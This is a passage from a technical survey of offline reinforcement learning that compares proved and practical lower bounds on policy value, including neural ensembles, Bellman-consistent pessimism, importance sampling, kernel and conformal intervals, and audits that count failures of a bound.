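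For linear models, the theory supports using disagreement to rank state-action pairs by uncertainty, but the multiplier that turns disagreement into a bound has to come from the theorem. Both papers tune the amount of pessimism in their experiments.

With neural networks, even the ranking is no longer proved. Bai and colleagues found that penalising the targets of recorded transitions did not control the networks' predictions for other actions. Weight decay, which corresponds to the term λI in Λ, was not enough either. They therefore add artificial records that pair states from the dataset with actions from the current policy. Each artificial record's target is the network's own prediction minus a multiple of the disagreement, and the multiple starts high and falls during training. In a linear model these records serve the same purpose as λI, but for networks the justification is experimental.

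### The gradient as a list of features

In the wide-network limit, training barely changes the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. The network then behaves like a linear model:

f(x; W) ≈ f(x; W₀) + g(x)ᵀ(W − W₀)

W₀ is the initial weights, and g(x) is the gradient of the network's output with respect to the weights, evaluated at W₀. Neural lower-confidence-bound methods replace φ(x) with g(x) and subtract β√(gᵀΛ⁻¹g) from the value estimate. Since Λ has a row and a column for every weight, a network with a million weights needs a matrix with 10¹² entries.

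One shortcut is to keep only the diagonal of Λ, but this can be badly wrong. When all 10,000 records have the features (0.5, 0.5), the square root at (1, 0) is 0.02 with the diagonal and 0.71 with the full matrix, so the diagonal makes the penalty 35 times too small. In *VIPeR*, Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2023) nevertheless found that the full matrix did not always lead to better decisions than the diagonal, which they take as a reason to doubt how well gradient-based uncertainty works in practice.

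Their own method, VIPeR, avoids the matrix altogether by using an ensemble:

1. Split the K episodes into H groups of K′ = K/H, one group for each step.
2. Start at the last step and work backwards. At step h, use only that step's group and form the targets r + Ṽ(s′), where Ṽ is the value estimate for the next step.
3. Make M copies of the targets and add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each one.
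4. Train one network on each copy by gradient descent. All M networks start from the same weights, and weight decay pulls each towards those weights plus its own random shift.
5. At every state-action pair, take the lowest of the M predictions, cut off at 0 and at twice the largest possible value.
6. In each state, choose the action with the highest result. That result becomes Ṽ for the step before.

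Splitting the data means the proof does not have to cover every possible value function, but the splitting also widens the bound by a factor of √H.

VIPeR's networks share their initial weights, unlike the members of a deep ensemble, so their spread comes only from noise that the user chose. Each prediction is approximately normal around the noise-free fit, with standard deviation σ√(gᵀΛ⁻¹g). If σ is at least as large as the β that a valid penalty would need, any prediction at least one standard deviation below the fit is also below the true backup. Each network has a 16% chance of predicting that low, so the chance that none of M networks does falls as 0.84ᴹ. Getting at least one such prediction at all 256 pairs of the grid, for 100 steps and δ = 0.05, takes 77 networks per step. With 10⁸² pairs, it would take only about 1,140.

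All the networks at one step train towards the same pessimistic estimate Ṽ. Ghasemipour and colleagues showed that this design can turn a penalty into a bonus. It is safe here because the minimum at each step covers the whole error of that step's regression, not just the disagreement about the next pair.

### What VIPeR's theorem assumes

The guarantee rests on the following conditions.

- The environment has finitely many states and actions, though the number can be enormous. Each pair enters the network as a vector of length 1.
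- The network has one hidden layer of rectified linear units. Training changes only the weights leading into that layer, and the units start in pairs that cancel, so the initial output is 0.
- The width is at least of the order K′¹⁰(H+1)² log(3K′H/δ), and it must meet several further polynomial conditions.
- Gradient descent takes small steps, and enough of them to get close to the best fit.
- The true backup of every function with values between 0 and H+1 is a function that an infinitely wide network can compute with weights limited by a constant B. Assumptions of this kind go by the name of completeness.
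- The noise has the standard deviation σ = 1 + √λ B + (H+1) √( d̃ log(1+K′/λ) + 2 + 2 log(3H/δ) ), with λ = 1 + H/K.

The effective dimension d̃ is roughly the number of directions in which the gradients of the data spread out. One can compute it from the recorded states and actions.

With probability at least 1 − 2δ − MH/m², where m is the width, the lowest prediction then exceeds the true backup by at most a small amount at every pair. This gives a lower bound on the returned policy's value. A second theorem adds the assumption that the optimal policy visits no pair more than κ times as often as the dataset does. Its regret bound grows, apart from constants and logarithms, as

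κ H^(5/2) d̃ / √K

Nguyen-Tang and Arora call the completeness assumption mild because the class can approximate any continuous function as B grows. But B is part of the noise, so enlarging the class widens the bound. The assumption also applies to every function, even one that jumps from 0 to 100 between two similar states. If actions have deterministic outcomes, as in many simulators, the backup of such a function also jumps, and B has to be very large.

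### Putting numbers into the bound

Let κ = 1, H = 100 and d̃ = 10, and suppose the dataset contains a million episodes. The expression above then equals 1,000, although no return can exceed 100. It falls to 100 at 100 million episodes, so the bound is informative only with more episodes than that.

The paper also states the bound with its constants and logarithms. For 256 state-action pairs, δ = 0.05 and a negligible B, regret is then at most 214,000. If the effective dimension stayed at 10, the bound would fall to 100 at about 29 trillion episodes.

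The lower bound on value is no more informative. Suppose the million episodes are spread evenly over ten directions, which leaves 1,000 records per direction at each step. The networks' predictions then have a standard deviation of about 34, and the lowest of the 77 predictions is about 80 below the fit. As in the linear example, the estimate is 0 at every step. It can't rise above 0 until there are about 12 billion episodes.

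The next table compares the theorem's settings for this example with those that Nguyen-Tang and Arora used for simulated robots.

| Setting | Theorem, a million episodes | Robot experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Width of a hidden layer | about 10⁴⁵, times a constant | 256 |
| Noise σ | about 1,070, plus B | 0.01 |
| Networks | 77 for each of 100 steps | 10 |
| Data | a separate group for each step | all used together |
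| Extra penalty on unfamiliar actions | none | needed to learn a good policy |

The robot version scored higher on average than PBRL (78.2 against 74.4), but it is a different algorithm from the one in the theorem. In smaller tests with a single decision per episode, both the noise and the number of networks were chosen by search.

VIPeR's theorem refutes the 2020 claim as Buckman and colleagues worded it, because it gives a proved bound for a neural method. But the proof applies to networks that nobody can build, and even for those the bound is vacuous at realistic amounts of data.

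Such constants are arguably by-products of the proof, and the true error may be far below the bound. Regret that shrinks as 1/√K is also what one would hope for. These are good reasons to use the method, but they do not help someone who has to state a number, because nobody knows how much smaller the constants could safely be. The rate also depends on d̃ staying small. In the worst case, d̃ grows slightly faster than √K′ and the regret bound never shrinks, though Nguyen-Tang and Arora expect d̃ to be much smaller in practice.

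A more basic objection is that practical networks learn features, so g(x) changes during training. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a version of the wide-network guarantee, which requires a width much larger than the training set, small learning rates, and no momentum or other common training aids. At ordinary widths, the assumptions about the function class and the effective dimension may all fail together, so the paper advises treating such networks as possibly misspecified and relying on other safeguards.

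One could stay within the theory by using a very wide network, or by using regression with the neural tangent kernel directly, but this gives up learned features, which are a large part of the reason for using deep networks. The infinite-width limit is still a common tool for analysis. *Generalization in offline RL* uses it to describe the mean and covariance of an ensemble at any point during training.

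### Keeping every value function that fits the data

In *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Cheng and colleagues give a method that works with any class of functions and needs no penalty at individual state-action pairs. They start with a class F of candidate value functions and a class Π of candidate policies. For each policy, they discard the functions that clearly violate the Bellman equation on the data, then use the lowest starting value among the remaining functions as the policy's lower bound.

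To measure the violation, let y = r + γf(s′,a′) be the target that a candidate f produces, averaged over the policy's actions a′. The estimated Bellman error of f is

(average of (f(s,a) − y)²) − min over f′ in F of (average of (f′(s,a) − y)²)

The first average includes the randomness of rewards and next states, which would make even the true value function look wrong. The average for the best-fitting f′ includes the same randomness, so the subtraction removes it.

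A function stays if its estimated error is at most

ε = 139 V_max² log(|F||Π|/δ) / n + 39 ε_F

where V_max is the largest possible value, n is the number of independent transitions and ε_F measures how far the class is from containing the true value functions. Unlike Jin and colleagues' c, the constants here are explicit.

If γ = 0.99, then V_max = 100. Suppose that F and Π contain only 1,000 functions each and that ε_F = 0. With a million transitions and δ = 0.05, ε is 23. The function that is 0 everywhere has the reward as its target, so its estimated Bellman error is at most 1. If F contains this function, it remains a candidate, and the lower bound is 0 for every policy, until the dataset has at least 23 million transitions. For two networks with 10,000 weights each, stored as 32-bit numbers, the dataset would need about 620 billion transitions.

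The approach has two advantages. A penalty at every pair adds up the worst cases of many separate steps, whereas this approach requires a single function to fit all the data at once. In linear problems with few actions, this reduces the data requirement by a factor of about d compared with Jin and colleagues. The bound also holds under weaker assumptions than VIPeR's. If F contains the true value function of every candidate policy, a condition called realizability, the threshold keeps all these functions and every lower bound holds. Completeness affects only how tight the bounds are.

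Searching all the functions and policies is infeasible for networks, and Xie and colleagues describe this version as computationally inefficient. They also give a practical variant with a somewhat weaker guarantee. Both versions need ε_F, which is unknown for a network. If someone sets it too low, the threshold may discard the true value function, and the bound can then be too high without warning.

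In *Neural Network Approximation for Pessimistic Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Jiao and colleagues apply a related scheme to deep networks outside the wide-network limit. The required width grows more slowly than the square root of the number of records, and they allow successive records to depend on each other as long as the dependence fades quickly. They keep the completeness assumption and also assume that value functions and policies are smooth.

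Their error bound shrinks as n^(−ζ/(d+2ζ)), ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is now the number of input coordinates and ζ ≥ 1 measures smoothness. With ζ = 2, halving the bound takes about 4,000 times as much data for 20 coordinates and about 5×10¹⁵ times as much for 100. Wu and colleagues prove better rates for data that lie near a low-dimensional surface, as camera images plausibly do.

This theorem uses the most realistic network of the group, but it cannot provide a confidence bound. It bounds the expected regret on a pessimistic objective, and the constants in that bound depend on the unknown mismatch between the data and the learned policy. It also assumes that training solves the optimisation problem exactly.

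### Why representing the true value is not enough

Nearly all of these results assume completeness, which is much harder to justify than realizability, the assumption that the network can represent the true value function. But realizability alone is not enough. Yin and colleagues report that Wang, Foster and Kakade, and separately Zanette, proved that offline learning with linear functions can require exponentially many records even when realizability holds. Foster and colleagues then showed that, if the number of states is unlimited, realizability is not enough even when the data represent all policies well.

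A model with 100 steps and a single weight per step shows how errors can grow. The value estimate at step h is w_h times the feature of the pair. All expected rewards are 0, so the true value function is 0 everywhere and w_h = 0 represents it exactly. Every recorded pair has the feature 1, and the policy's next pair always has the feature 1.2. Each backup therefore sets w_h to 1.2 w_{h+1} plus new noise. An error of 0.01 at the last step becomes 0.01 × 1.2⁹⁹, or about 690,000, at the first. If rewards have a standard deviation of 1, reducing the effect of the last step's error on the first step's estimate to 1 takes about 5×10¹⁵ records. Cutting off the estimates at the largest possible value would hide this growth but leave the estimates useless.

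Now suppose every pair with feature 1.2 ends the episode. The true backup at such a pair is 0, but the model predicts 1.2 w_h. The class therefore contains the true value function but not the backups of its other members, so completeness fails. This cannot happen in a linear Markov decision process, because next-state probabilities must add up to 1 at every pair. With a single feature, they therefore cannot be 1.2 times as large at one pair as at another.

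The example only shows one algorithm failing, and a different one might account for the end of the episode. The theorems are stronger because they construct problems in which every algorithm fails unless it has exponentially many records. They do not invalidate the lower bounds of Xie and colleagues. A bound of 0 is always valid, and under realizability alone it may be impossible to do much better with any feasible amount of data.

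A larger neural network is more likely to meet the condition of containing the true value function, but the other condition becomes more demanding because the network must represent the backups of more functions. Data can reveal some failures of this second condition. If, for some f in the class, a bigger network predicts the targets r + γf(s′,a′) clearly better on held-out records than the best network in the class, then the class lacks the backup of f. Finding no such f is weaker evidence that the condition holds, because one can test only a few functions, and only at the state-action pairs in the data.

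## Bounding a policy's return directly

Completeness and network width matter only because the methods so far bound a network's value estimate. Someone certifying a single finished policy can ignore that estimate and bound the policy's average return, treating the policy as a black box.

### Running the policy

The simplest way is to run it. Suppose 1,000 independent episodes have returns between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.6. Hoeffding's inequality gives the 95% lower bound

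0.6 − √( ln(1/0.05) / (2 × 1000) ) = 0.6 − 0.039 = 0.561

This bound holds regardless of which network chose the actions or how bad its value estimates were. It requires only a fixed policy, known limits on returns, and an environment that does not change afterwards. The empirical Bernstein inequality, which uses the sample variance, gives a tighter bound when returns vary little. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the bound is 0.583.

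A discounted return sums rewards over infinitely many steps, but if rewards are never negative, cutting an episode short can't raise its return, so the lower bound stays valid. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the maximum return is 100, and stopping after 460 steps loses at most 1. About 150 such episodes, or 69,000 steps, bring the amount subtracted down to 10. The count-based bound on the 64-square grid needed 1.2 billion transitions to reach the same amount, because it added up a worst case for every state and action. Rollouts only estimate the value of one policy and don't show which states are uncertain, so they are little help in finding a good policy.

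### Reweighting old episodes

Offline learning rules out new episodes, but old ones can stand in for them. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, multiply the return of each recorded episode by an importance weight:

weight = product over all steps of π(a|s) / π_old(a|s)

Here π is the new policy and π_old is the one that collected the data. An episode that π would produce twice as often as π_old counts twice. The unknown transition probabilities cancel because both policies run in the same environment. The mean of the weighted returns is the value of π, so Hoeffding's inequality can be used to bound that value, but the range of the weighted returns is now as large as the largest weight.

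If the ratio can reach 2 at each of 10 steps, the weight can reach 2¹⁰ = 1,024. With 1,000 episodes, the amount subtracted grows from 0.039 to about 40, which makes the bound vacuous.

Suppose the old policy chose between two actions by flipping a coin, and the new one always takes the first. If episodes last ten steps, about one in 1,024 matches the new policy at every step. That episode gets a weight of 1,024 and the others get 0, so a dataset of 1,024 episodes contains about one usable episode. Jiang and Huang (2020) note in *Minimax Value Interval for Off-Policy Evaluation and Policy Optimization* that the variance of any unbiased estimator grows exponentially with the number of steps.

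The method also requires the probabilities with which the old policy chose its actions, which a hospital's records do not contain. If π sometimes takes an action that π_old never took, the lower bound is still valid as long as returns can't be negative. Episodes containing that action are absent from the data, so they in effect count as returns of 0.

### Capping the weighted returns

Thomas and colleagues' main contribution is a way to avoid paying for the largest conceivable weight. They replace every weighted return above some threshold c by c. This can only lower the mean, so a lower bound on the capped mean is also a lower bound on the policy's value. If Y is the average of the n capped returns and V is their sample variance, then with probability at least 1−δ

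value ≥ Y − √( 2V ln(2/δ) / n ) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n−1))

They tested this on a simplified version of mountain car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car has to get up a hill. They used 100,000 episodes of 20 steps each. The weighted returns averaged 0.191, and the largest was about 316, although a weighted return could in principle exceed a billion.

| Inequality | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|
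| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | −129,703 |
| Anderson (depends on the largest observed value) | 0.055 |
| Capped returns | 0.154 |

The best threshold was about 100. The threshold must not depend on the returns used to compute the bound, so Thomas and colleagues set aside a twentieth of the episodes to choose it.

Thomas and colleagues also used a simulator built from the records of a large company's website, where the policy picks advertisements over 20 steps. The existing policy earned 0.0765 clicks per visitor and the new one 0.086. With two million simulated visitors, about a week's traffic on the real site, the lower bound for the new policy was 0.077. This guaranteed an improvement with 95% confidence, but they thought the guaranteed improvement might be too small to justify the cost of switching, so they simulated another three million visitors.

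Capping helps if most of the value comes from episodes with moderate weights, but in the coin-flipping example all of it comes from the rare matching episodes. The bound rises above 0 only after about 22 matches, which takes about 22,000 episodes with 10 steps each, or 23 million with 20 steps each. *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (2020) limits the weights instead of the weighted returns, and must account for the resulting bias separately.

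A neural value estimate can help here even when its accuracy is unknown. For a single decision, the doubly robust estimate is the network's predicted value for the new policy, plus the weight times the difference between the observed reward and the network's prediction for the recorded action. This estimate is unbiased for any network trained on other data, and it varies less when the network is accurate. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) applies Hoeffding's inequality to such estimates, but notes that strict intervals are usually too pessimistic in practice, so people use normal approximations. Another option is to resample the weighted returns, which can need about a tenth as much data as concentration inequalities, according to *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016). Both methods give only approximate intervals, and they are less reliable when the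 weights are heavy-tailed.

### Ratios of visits

Multiplying the ratios along an episode makes the range needlessly large if different histories lead to the same state. Instead, we can weight each transition by a marginal ratio w(s,a), which is the discounted frequency of the state-action pair under the new policy divided by its frequency in the data. If the actions in the coin-flipping example affect only the immediate reward and not the next state, the marginal ratio is 2 or 0 at every step. The range is then 2 instead of 1,024, and 1,000 episodes give a slack of 0.08. The marginal ratio doesn't reduce the range if every history leads to a different state.

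The catch is that nobody knows w, so it has to come from a model. Jiang and Huang deal with errors in that model by combining w with a candidate value function q:

L(w,q) = q(start) + E[ w(s,a) × ( r + γq(s′,a′) − q(s,a) ) ]

The expectation is over the data, and a′ is the new policy's action. If q is the true value function, the bracket averages 0 at every pair, so L equals the policy's value for any w. L also equals the policy's value for any q if w is the true ratio.

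Suppose a policy makes a single decision between two actions that are equally common in the data. The new policy always takes the first, whose mean reward is 0.6, so its true ratio is 2. If the model estimates 1.8, then L = 0.54 + 0.1q, where q is the candidate value of the first action. We know only that q lies between 0 and 1, so the 10% error in the ratio leaves an interval of length 0.1 for the policy's value, from 0.54 to 0.64.

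In general, one minimizes L over a class of value functions, then chooses the w that maximizes this minimum. The result is a valid lower bound if the class contains the true value function. Exchanging the roles of the value function and the ratio w gives an interval that is valid if the class of ratios contains the true ratio. For convex classes, the two intervals have the same endpoints in reverse order, so one can compute both endpoints and use the smaller as the lower bound. This bound is valid if either class contains the true function, even if one doesn't know which class does.

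Jiang and Huang ignore sampling error in most of this work. In their experiments with neural networks on a pole-balancing task, the interval often missed the true value when there was little data. Resampling fixed this in the tests, but they give no proof that it works. They warn against taking such intervals at face value in applications, because no one can verify that either class is right. With networks, training may also fail to find the lowest L, which makes the supposed lower bound too high.

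### Value functions that satisfy the Bellman equation

*Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (2020) does account for sampling error. Like Xie and colleagues' method, it keeps every value function that fits the data and reports the lowest starting value among them. The two methods differ in how they measure the fit. Let e_i = q(s_i,a_i) − r_i − γq(s′_i,a′_i) be the error of q on record i. For the true value function, these errors are only noise and average 0. The kernel Bellman loss multiplies the errors of pairs of records, so that the noise cancels:

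loss(q) = √( (1/n²) Σ_i Σ_j e_i k(x_i,x_j) e_j )

The kernel k measures how similar two state-action pairs x_i and x_j are.

Feng, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Non-asymptotic Confidence Intervals of Off-policy Evaluation*, prove that the loss of the true value function is, with probability at least 1−δ, no more than

√( 2c ln(2/δ) / n )

where c is the largest possible value of e²k(x,x). Their assumption about the data is remarkably weak. Each reward and next state must come from the true environment, but the actions may come from any mixture of unknown policies, and later records may depend on earlier ones. Importance sampling permits neither the unknown policies nor, within an episode, the dependence.

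With γ = 0.99, values up to 100 and k at most 1, c is at most 10,000. A million transitions then give a threshold of 0.27. A function that is too low by 27 everywhere has an error of 0.27 at each pair, just within the threshold. If the class contains such a function, the lower bound is about 27 below the true value, which is loose but not vacuous. Narrower kernels and richer classes loosen it further.

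The bound depends on the class of functions assumed to contain the true value function. Feng and colleagues prove that without this assumption, the interval is infinite unless the data include practically every starting state. They use a ball in a kernel function space, which makes the calculation feasible, but concede that nobody can check whether the ball contains the true value function. Data can only rule out a class, which happens when no function in it meets the threshold.

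### Split conformal prediction

Conformal methods avoid assumptions about function classes altogether, but they answer a different question. Suppose a network predicts the return of an episode from its starting state. Split conformal prediction turns this prediction into an interval as follows:

1. Divide the recorded episodes into a training set and a calibration set of n episodes.
2. Train the network on the training set only.
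3. For each calibration episode, compute the score |return − prediction|.
4. Sort the scores, and let q be the one in position ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, counting from the smallest. The brackets mean rounding up. If the position is greater than n, q is infinite.
5. For a new episode, report the prediction plus or minus q.

For an 80% interval from nine calibration episodes, q is the 8th smallest score, because ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8. If the scores are 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.13, 0.17 and 0.30, then q = 0.17. A prediction of 0.6 becomes the interval from 0.43 to 0.77.

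The guarantee requires only that the new episode and the calibration episodes are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The new episode's score is then equally likely to take any of the ten ranks, and the interval misses only if the score ranks in the top two. A poor network makes the interval wide but doesn't weaken the guarantee. A 95% interval requires at least 19 calibration episodes.

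But this interval is for the return of one episode, whereas a value is an average over episodes. Suppose a robot earns 1 in 96% of its episodes and crashes in the other 4%, for a return of −1,000. "At least 1" is a correct 95% lower limit for the next episode, though the expected return is about −39. The one-episode limit can also be too low for the mean. If returns are 1 or 0 with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the 95% lower limit for one episode is 0 however much data there is, while 1,000 episodes are enough to bound the mean from below at about 0.56.

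### Coverage on average and at each state

The 95% is also an average over starting states, so coverage may be lower for a particular patient. For example, an interval that covers every return from 90% of the states and only half of the returns from the rest has 95% coverage.

This is unavoidable without assumptions about the distribution. Wan, Li and Wu (2025), in *PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits*, cite a proof by Foygel Barber and colleagues that no non-trivial method can guarantee coverage at each point. When states are continuous, a new patient's exact state is almost certainly not in the data, so the data constrain the returns there no more than they constrain the returns of an action outside the data support. Calibrating separately on each of a few groups chosen in advance can still guarantee coverage within each group.

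The guarantee also averages over calibration sets. With 100 calibration cases, an 80% interval uses the 81st smallest score. For about 46% of possible calibration sets, the resulting interval covers fewer than 80% of new cases. "Probably approximately correct" (PAC) intervals prevent this. With probability at least 1−δ over the data, they cover at least a share 1−ε of new cases. For M calibration cases, one uses the score in position M − k, where k is the largest number for which

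P( Binomial(M, ε) ≤ k ) ≤ δ

With M = 100, ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, k is 14, so the interval uses the 86th smallest score. With δ = 0.01, it uses the 90th. This kind of guarantee gives a lower bound on the mean when returns can't be negative. If at least a share 1−ε of episodes have returns of at least a fixed ℓ, the expected return is at least (1−ε)ℓ.

Wan and colleagues extend PAC intervals to a new policy in problems with one decision per episode. They keep each record with probability w/B, where w is the ratio of the two policies' action probabilities and B is its largest value. The kept records are distributed exactly as if the new policy had produced them, but on average only one record in B is kept. If the old policy's probabilities are unknown, the share of outcomes the intervals are guaranteed to contain falls by the average error in the estimated ratio.

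In Wan and colleagues' simulations with 2,000 records and a target of 80%, their intervals reached the target in most cases and grew only moderately longer as δ fell from 0.5 to 0.01. An earlier conformal method generally fell short because it relied on a misspecified model of the rewards. Wan and colleagues leave sequential problems to future work. Over 10 steps with ratios up to 2, keeping whole episodes in this way would leave one episode in 1,024, so long horizons would again be a problem.

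### Intervals over long horizons

Gan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon*, shorten the horizon that the importance weights must cover to k steps. They train a model of the whole distribution of returns. For each calibration state, they add up the first k recorded rewards, with discounting, and complete the sum with a random draw from the model for the state reached after k steps. In their simplest example, the ratio can reach 1.5 per step, so weights stay below 3.4 for k = 3 but could reach about 190,000 over the full 30 steps.

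The price is that the guarantee now depends on the model. As the calibration set grows, coverage is at least 1−α minus half the average error in the weights, minus

√( 2Lγᵏ W )

where L is the highest density of the true return distribution, and W is the largest distance between the true and learned distributions, measured in units of return. With L = 0.16, W = 0.1, γ = 0.8 and k = 3, this subtracts 13 percentage points, so a nominal 90% interval guarantees only 77% even if the weights are perfect. With γ = 0.99, three steps would reduce the model's contribution W by only 3%.

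In practice the coverage was much better than this. The table shows results for the two-state example with γ = 0.8, 400 recorded episodes and a 90% target.

| Recorded steps k | Coverage, same policy | Length | Coverage, new policy | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 7.78 | 87% | 7.57 |
| 2 | 90% | 8.24 | 91% | 8.13 |
| 3 | 91% | 8.56 | 92% | 8.47 |
| 5 | 92% | 9.00 | 93% | 8.90 |
| 8 | 94% | 9.50 | 94% | 9.26 |

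Gan and colleagues recommend two or three steps. The new policy differed only mildly from the old one, so this was not a hard test, though coverage was also near 90% on mountain car. The intervals are long because individual returns vary. Even with unlimited data, the noise in the rewards alone would make any 90% interval for a single return at least 5.5 long, whereas a confidence interval for the expected return would keep shrinking.

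### Choosing how far to depart from a safe policy

Conformal methods can also control an average directly. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start from a policy π₀ whose expected loss is known to be acceptable and an optimised policy π₁ that might not be safe. They mix the two by limiting how much more often an action may occur than under π₀:

π_β(a|s) is proportional to min( π₁(a|s), β π₀(a|s) )

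Suppose π₀ takes two actions with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and π₁ takes them with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. Then β = 2 gives probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5. A very small β gives π₀, and a large one gives π₁.

The algorithm raises β step by step. At each value it estimates the expected loss by reweighting the data from the safe policy, counting the next, unseen action as the worst possible. It stops before the estimate exceeds the tolerance α. The expected loss of the chosen policy is then at most

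α + max(α, B−α) × ε

where B is the largest possible loss and ε measures how much the chosen β would change, in relative terms, if one record were replaced. If the loss is 1 minus a return between 0 and 1, this becomes a lower bound on expected return. However, it is an average over calibration sets as well, so the policy chosen from one particular dataset may do worse. The proof also uses exact weights, which are too expensive to compute, so the experiments approximate them.

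In one experiment, a small language model proposed token sequences in a simulated protein-design task where some sequences are infeasible. Without control, the infeasible share rose above 80%. The method kept it near the chosen tolerance, and tolerances above 60% led to slightly better designs, probably because fewer trials were wasted. In three data-selection tasks, the method kept violations at the 20% tolerance while prediction errors still fell.

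### Fixing the policy before looking at the data

Prinster and colleagues need a special proof because their policy depends on the calibration data, and ordinary bounds fail in that situation. Suppose 1,000 candidate policies all have an expected return of 0.5, each episode returns 0 or 1, and we run each policy for 100 episodes. With Hoeffding's inequality, we subtract 0.12 from each policy's average return to get a lower bound on its expected return. For any one policy, this bound is right 99.4% of the time. But if we pick the policy with the highest bound, that bound is above 0.5, and therefore wrong, 99.8% of the time.

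One remedy is to make the bounds hold for all 1,000 policies at once, which raises the amount subtracted to 0.22. Another is to run the winner for 100 new episodes, which keeps the amount at 0.12 and adds only 0.1% to the number of episodes. For a neural policy with 10,000 weights stored as 32-bit numbers, a bound that holds for every setting of the weights needs about 74,000 times as much data as a bound for one fixed policy, if both subtract the same amount. Ignoring sampling error, Jiang and Huang's lower bound also holds for every candidate policy if the class of value functions it uses contains each policy's true value function.

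For offline data, the practical version of the second remedy is to hold some episodes back, train on the rest, and release the policy only if the lower bound on its return, computed from the held-out episodes, is high enough. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh) gives a guarantee for this approach. The user picks a minimum performance, and the probability that the algorithm returns a policy below it is at most δ.

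The same restriction applies to everything else that affects the bound, including the threshold c, a learned ratio w and the number of steps k. Gan and colleagues chose one setting of their method using long simulated episodes, which an offline user would not have. The restriction also covers the amount of data. In the advertising example, Thomas and colleagues computed a bound after two million visitors and again after five million, when it had risen to 0.0803. Each bound is wrong at most 5% of the time, but the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 10%. Likewise, if a policy fails on the held-out episodes, testing a revised one requires either new data or a bound that allows for both attempts.

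## Testing a bound before relying on it

An offline user often cannot run the new policy and may not know the action probabilities that reweighting requires. That leaves a bound computed from a network, which rests on assumptions that the dataset cannot confirm. The user can still test the method wherever true values are available, such as in a simulator, on a similar task, or in a trial with little at stake. The result applies to the user's own problem only to the extent that the test setting resembles it.

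### Counting failures

An audit of a lower bound has five steps:

1. Before looking at any results, fix the policy, the bound, the way of choosing test states, the number of tests and the number of failures allowed.
2. Choose states at random from those that the optimised policy visits. Take only one from each episode, because states in the same episode resemble each other.
3. Run the policy many times from each state and average the discounted returns.
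4. Count a failure wherever the claimed lower bound is above the true value.
5. Divide the states into groups by their distance from the data, and count the failures in each group.

The averages in step 3 are noisy. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and 1,000 runs from a state average 0.60. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true value is at least 0.55 with 99% confidence. A claimed lower bound of 0.50 passes, while one of 0.58 should count as a failure, even though it may be right.

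If a bound is wrong in more than 5% of states, the chance that 59 independently chosen states all pass is below 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. So 59 tests without a failure support 95% coverage at 95% confidence. Allowing for the 1% error in step 3 raises the number to 60. *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017) gives the figure of 59 as Wilks' formula, along with 299 tests for 99% coverage at the same confidence. Ten tests without a failure support only 74% coverage, according to *Computation of Reliability Statistics for Success-Failure Experiments* (2023).

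A bound that is better than required can easily fail this audit. Allowing a few failures helps, but takes more tests.

| Failures allowed | Tests needed | Chance that a bound with 99% coverage passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |

Someone who plans 59 tests, sees one failure and then continues to 93 tests in total gives the bound two chances to pass. A bound with exactly 95% coverage would then pass 7.5% of the time instead of 5%.

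Tests like these can also set the size of a penalty. With 95% confidence, the largest of 59 errors is at least as large as 95% of all errors, but it is usually much larger than necessary. Hallee and Metzroth (2017) tried this on a normal distribution whose 95th percentile is 1.645, and got 2.313 from the largest of 59 values and 2.034 from the third largest of 124. The resulting bound must then be tested on new states.

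Step 5 matters because good results near the data can hide bad ones elsewhere. Suppose 90% of the test states are close to the data and the bound always holds there, but it holds in only 60% of the others. Overall coverage is 96%, so the bound would pass even a very large audit. Each group therefore needs its own 59 tests. With five groups, each needs 90 tests for all five conclusions to hold together with 95% confidence.

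### One dataset or many

Testing one trained network on many states measures the share of states where its bound holds. The guarantee of a confidence bound, however, is about how often the bound holds over repeated draws of the dataset. Each test of that guarantee requires collecting a new dataset, retraining the network and recomputing the bound, so 59 tests require 59 datasets. This is usually possible only in simulation.

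*Uncertainty Quantification and Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) ran this test 1,000 times on RiverSwim, a small problem in which a swimmer moves left or right along a river. The intervals had a nominal coverage of 95% and came from a formula that is correct for large samples. One version of the problem had six states and stored its values in a table. The other had 31 states and estimated most values by interpolating between a few of them.

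| Observations | Table, 6 states | Interpolation, 31 states |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 77% | 53% |
| 30,000 | 93% | – |
| 50,000 | 96% | – |
| 100,000 | – | 95% |
| 1,000,000 | – | 95% |

The intervals were too narrow even with 10,000 observations, an average of 833 for each of the table's 12 state-action pairs. No one could have detected this from a single dataset of that size.

Resampling methods have a similar weakness. Kostrikov and Nachum (2020), in *Statistical Bootstrapping for Uncertainty Estimation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, identify conditions under which resampling the dataset gives correct intervals for a policy's value. The dataset must be large enough and contain enough data on what the policy does. They say these conditions often fail in practice, though with some corrections they obtained accurate intervals in several settings, including small datasets. *Model-based Bootstrap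 for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used 10,000 simulations to determine the true distribution of errors. Coverage was often close to nominal when the evaluated policy had collected the data. Evaluating a different policy made the intervals much wider, particularly with few records.

The true values have to come from the environment. *CoinDICE* (2020) measured the coverage of its intervals for policy values over 200 trials. But in the tests with neural networks, it took the true value to be the median of a large ensemble trained on the same kind of offline data, deliberately allowing for the networks' approximation error. A bias common to all the networks would shift the interval and this median together, so the measured coverage would not reflect it.

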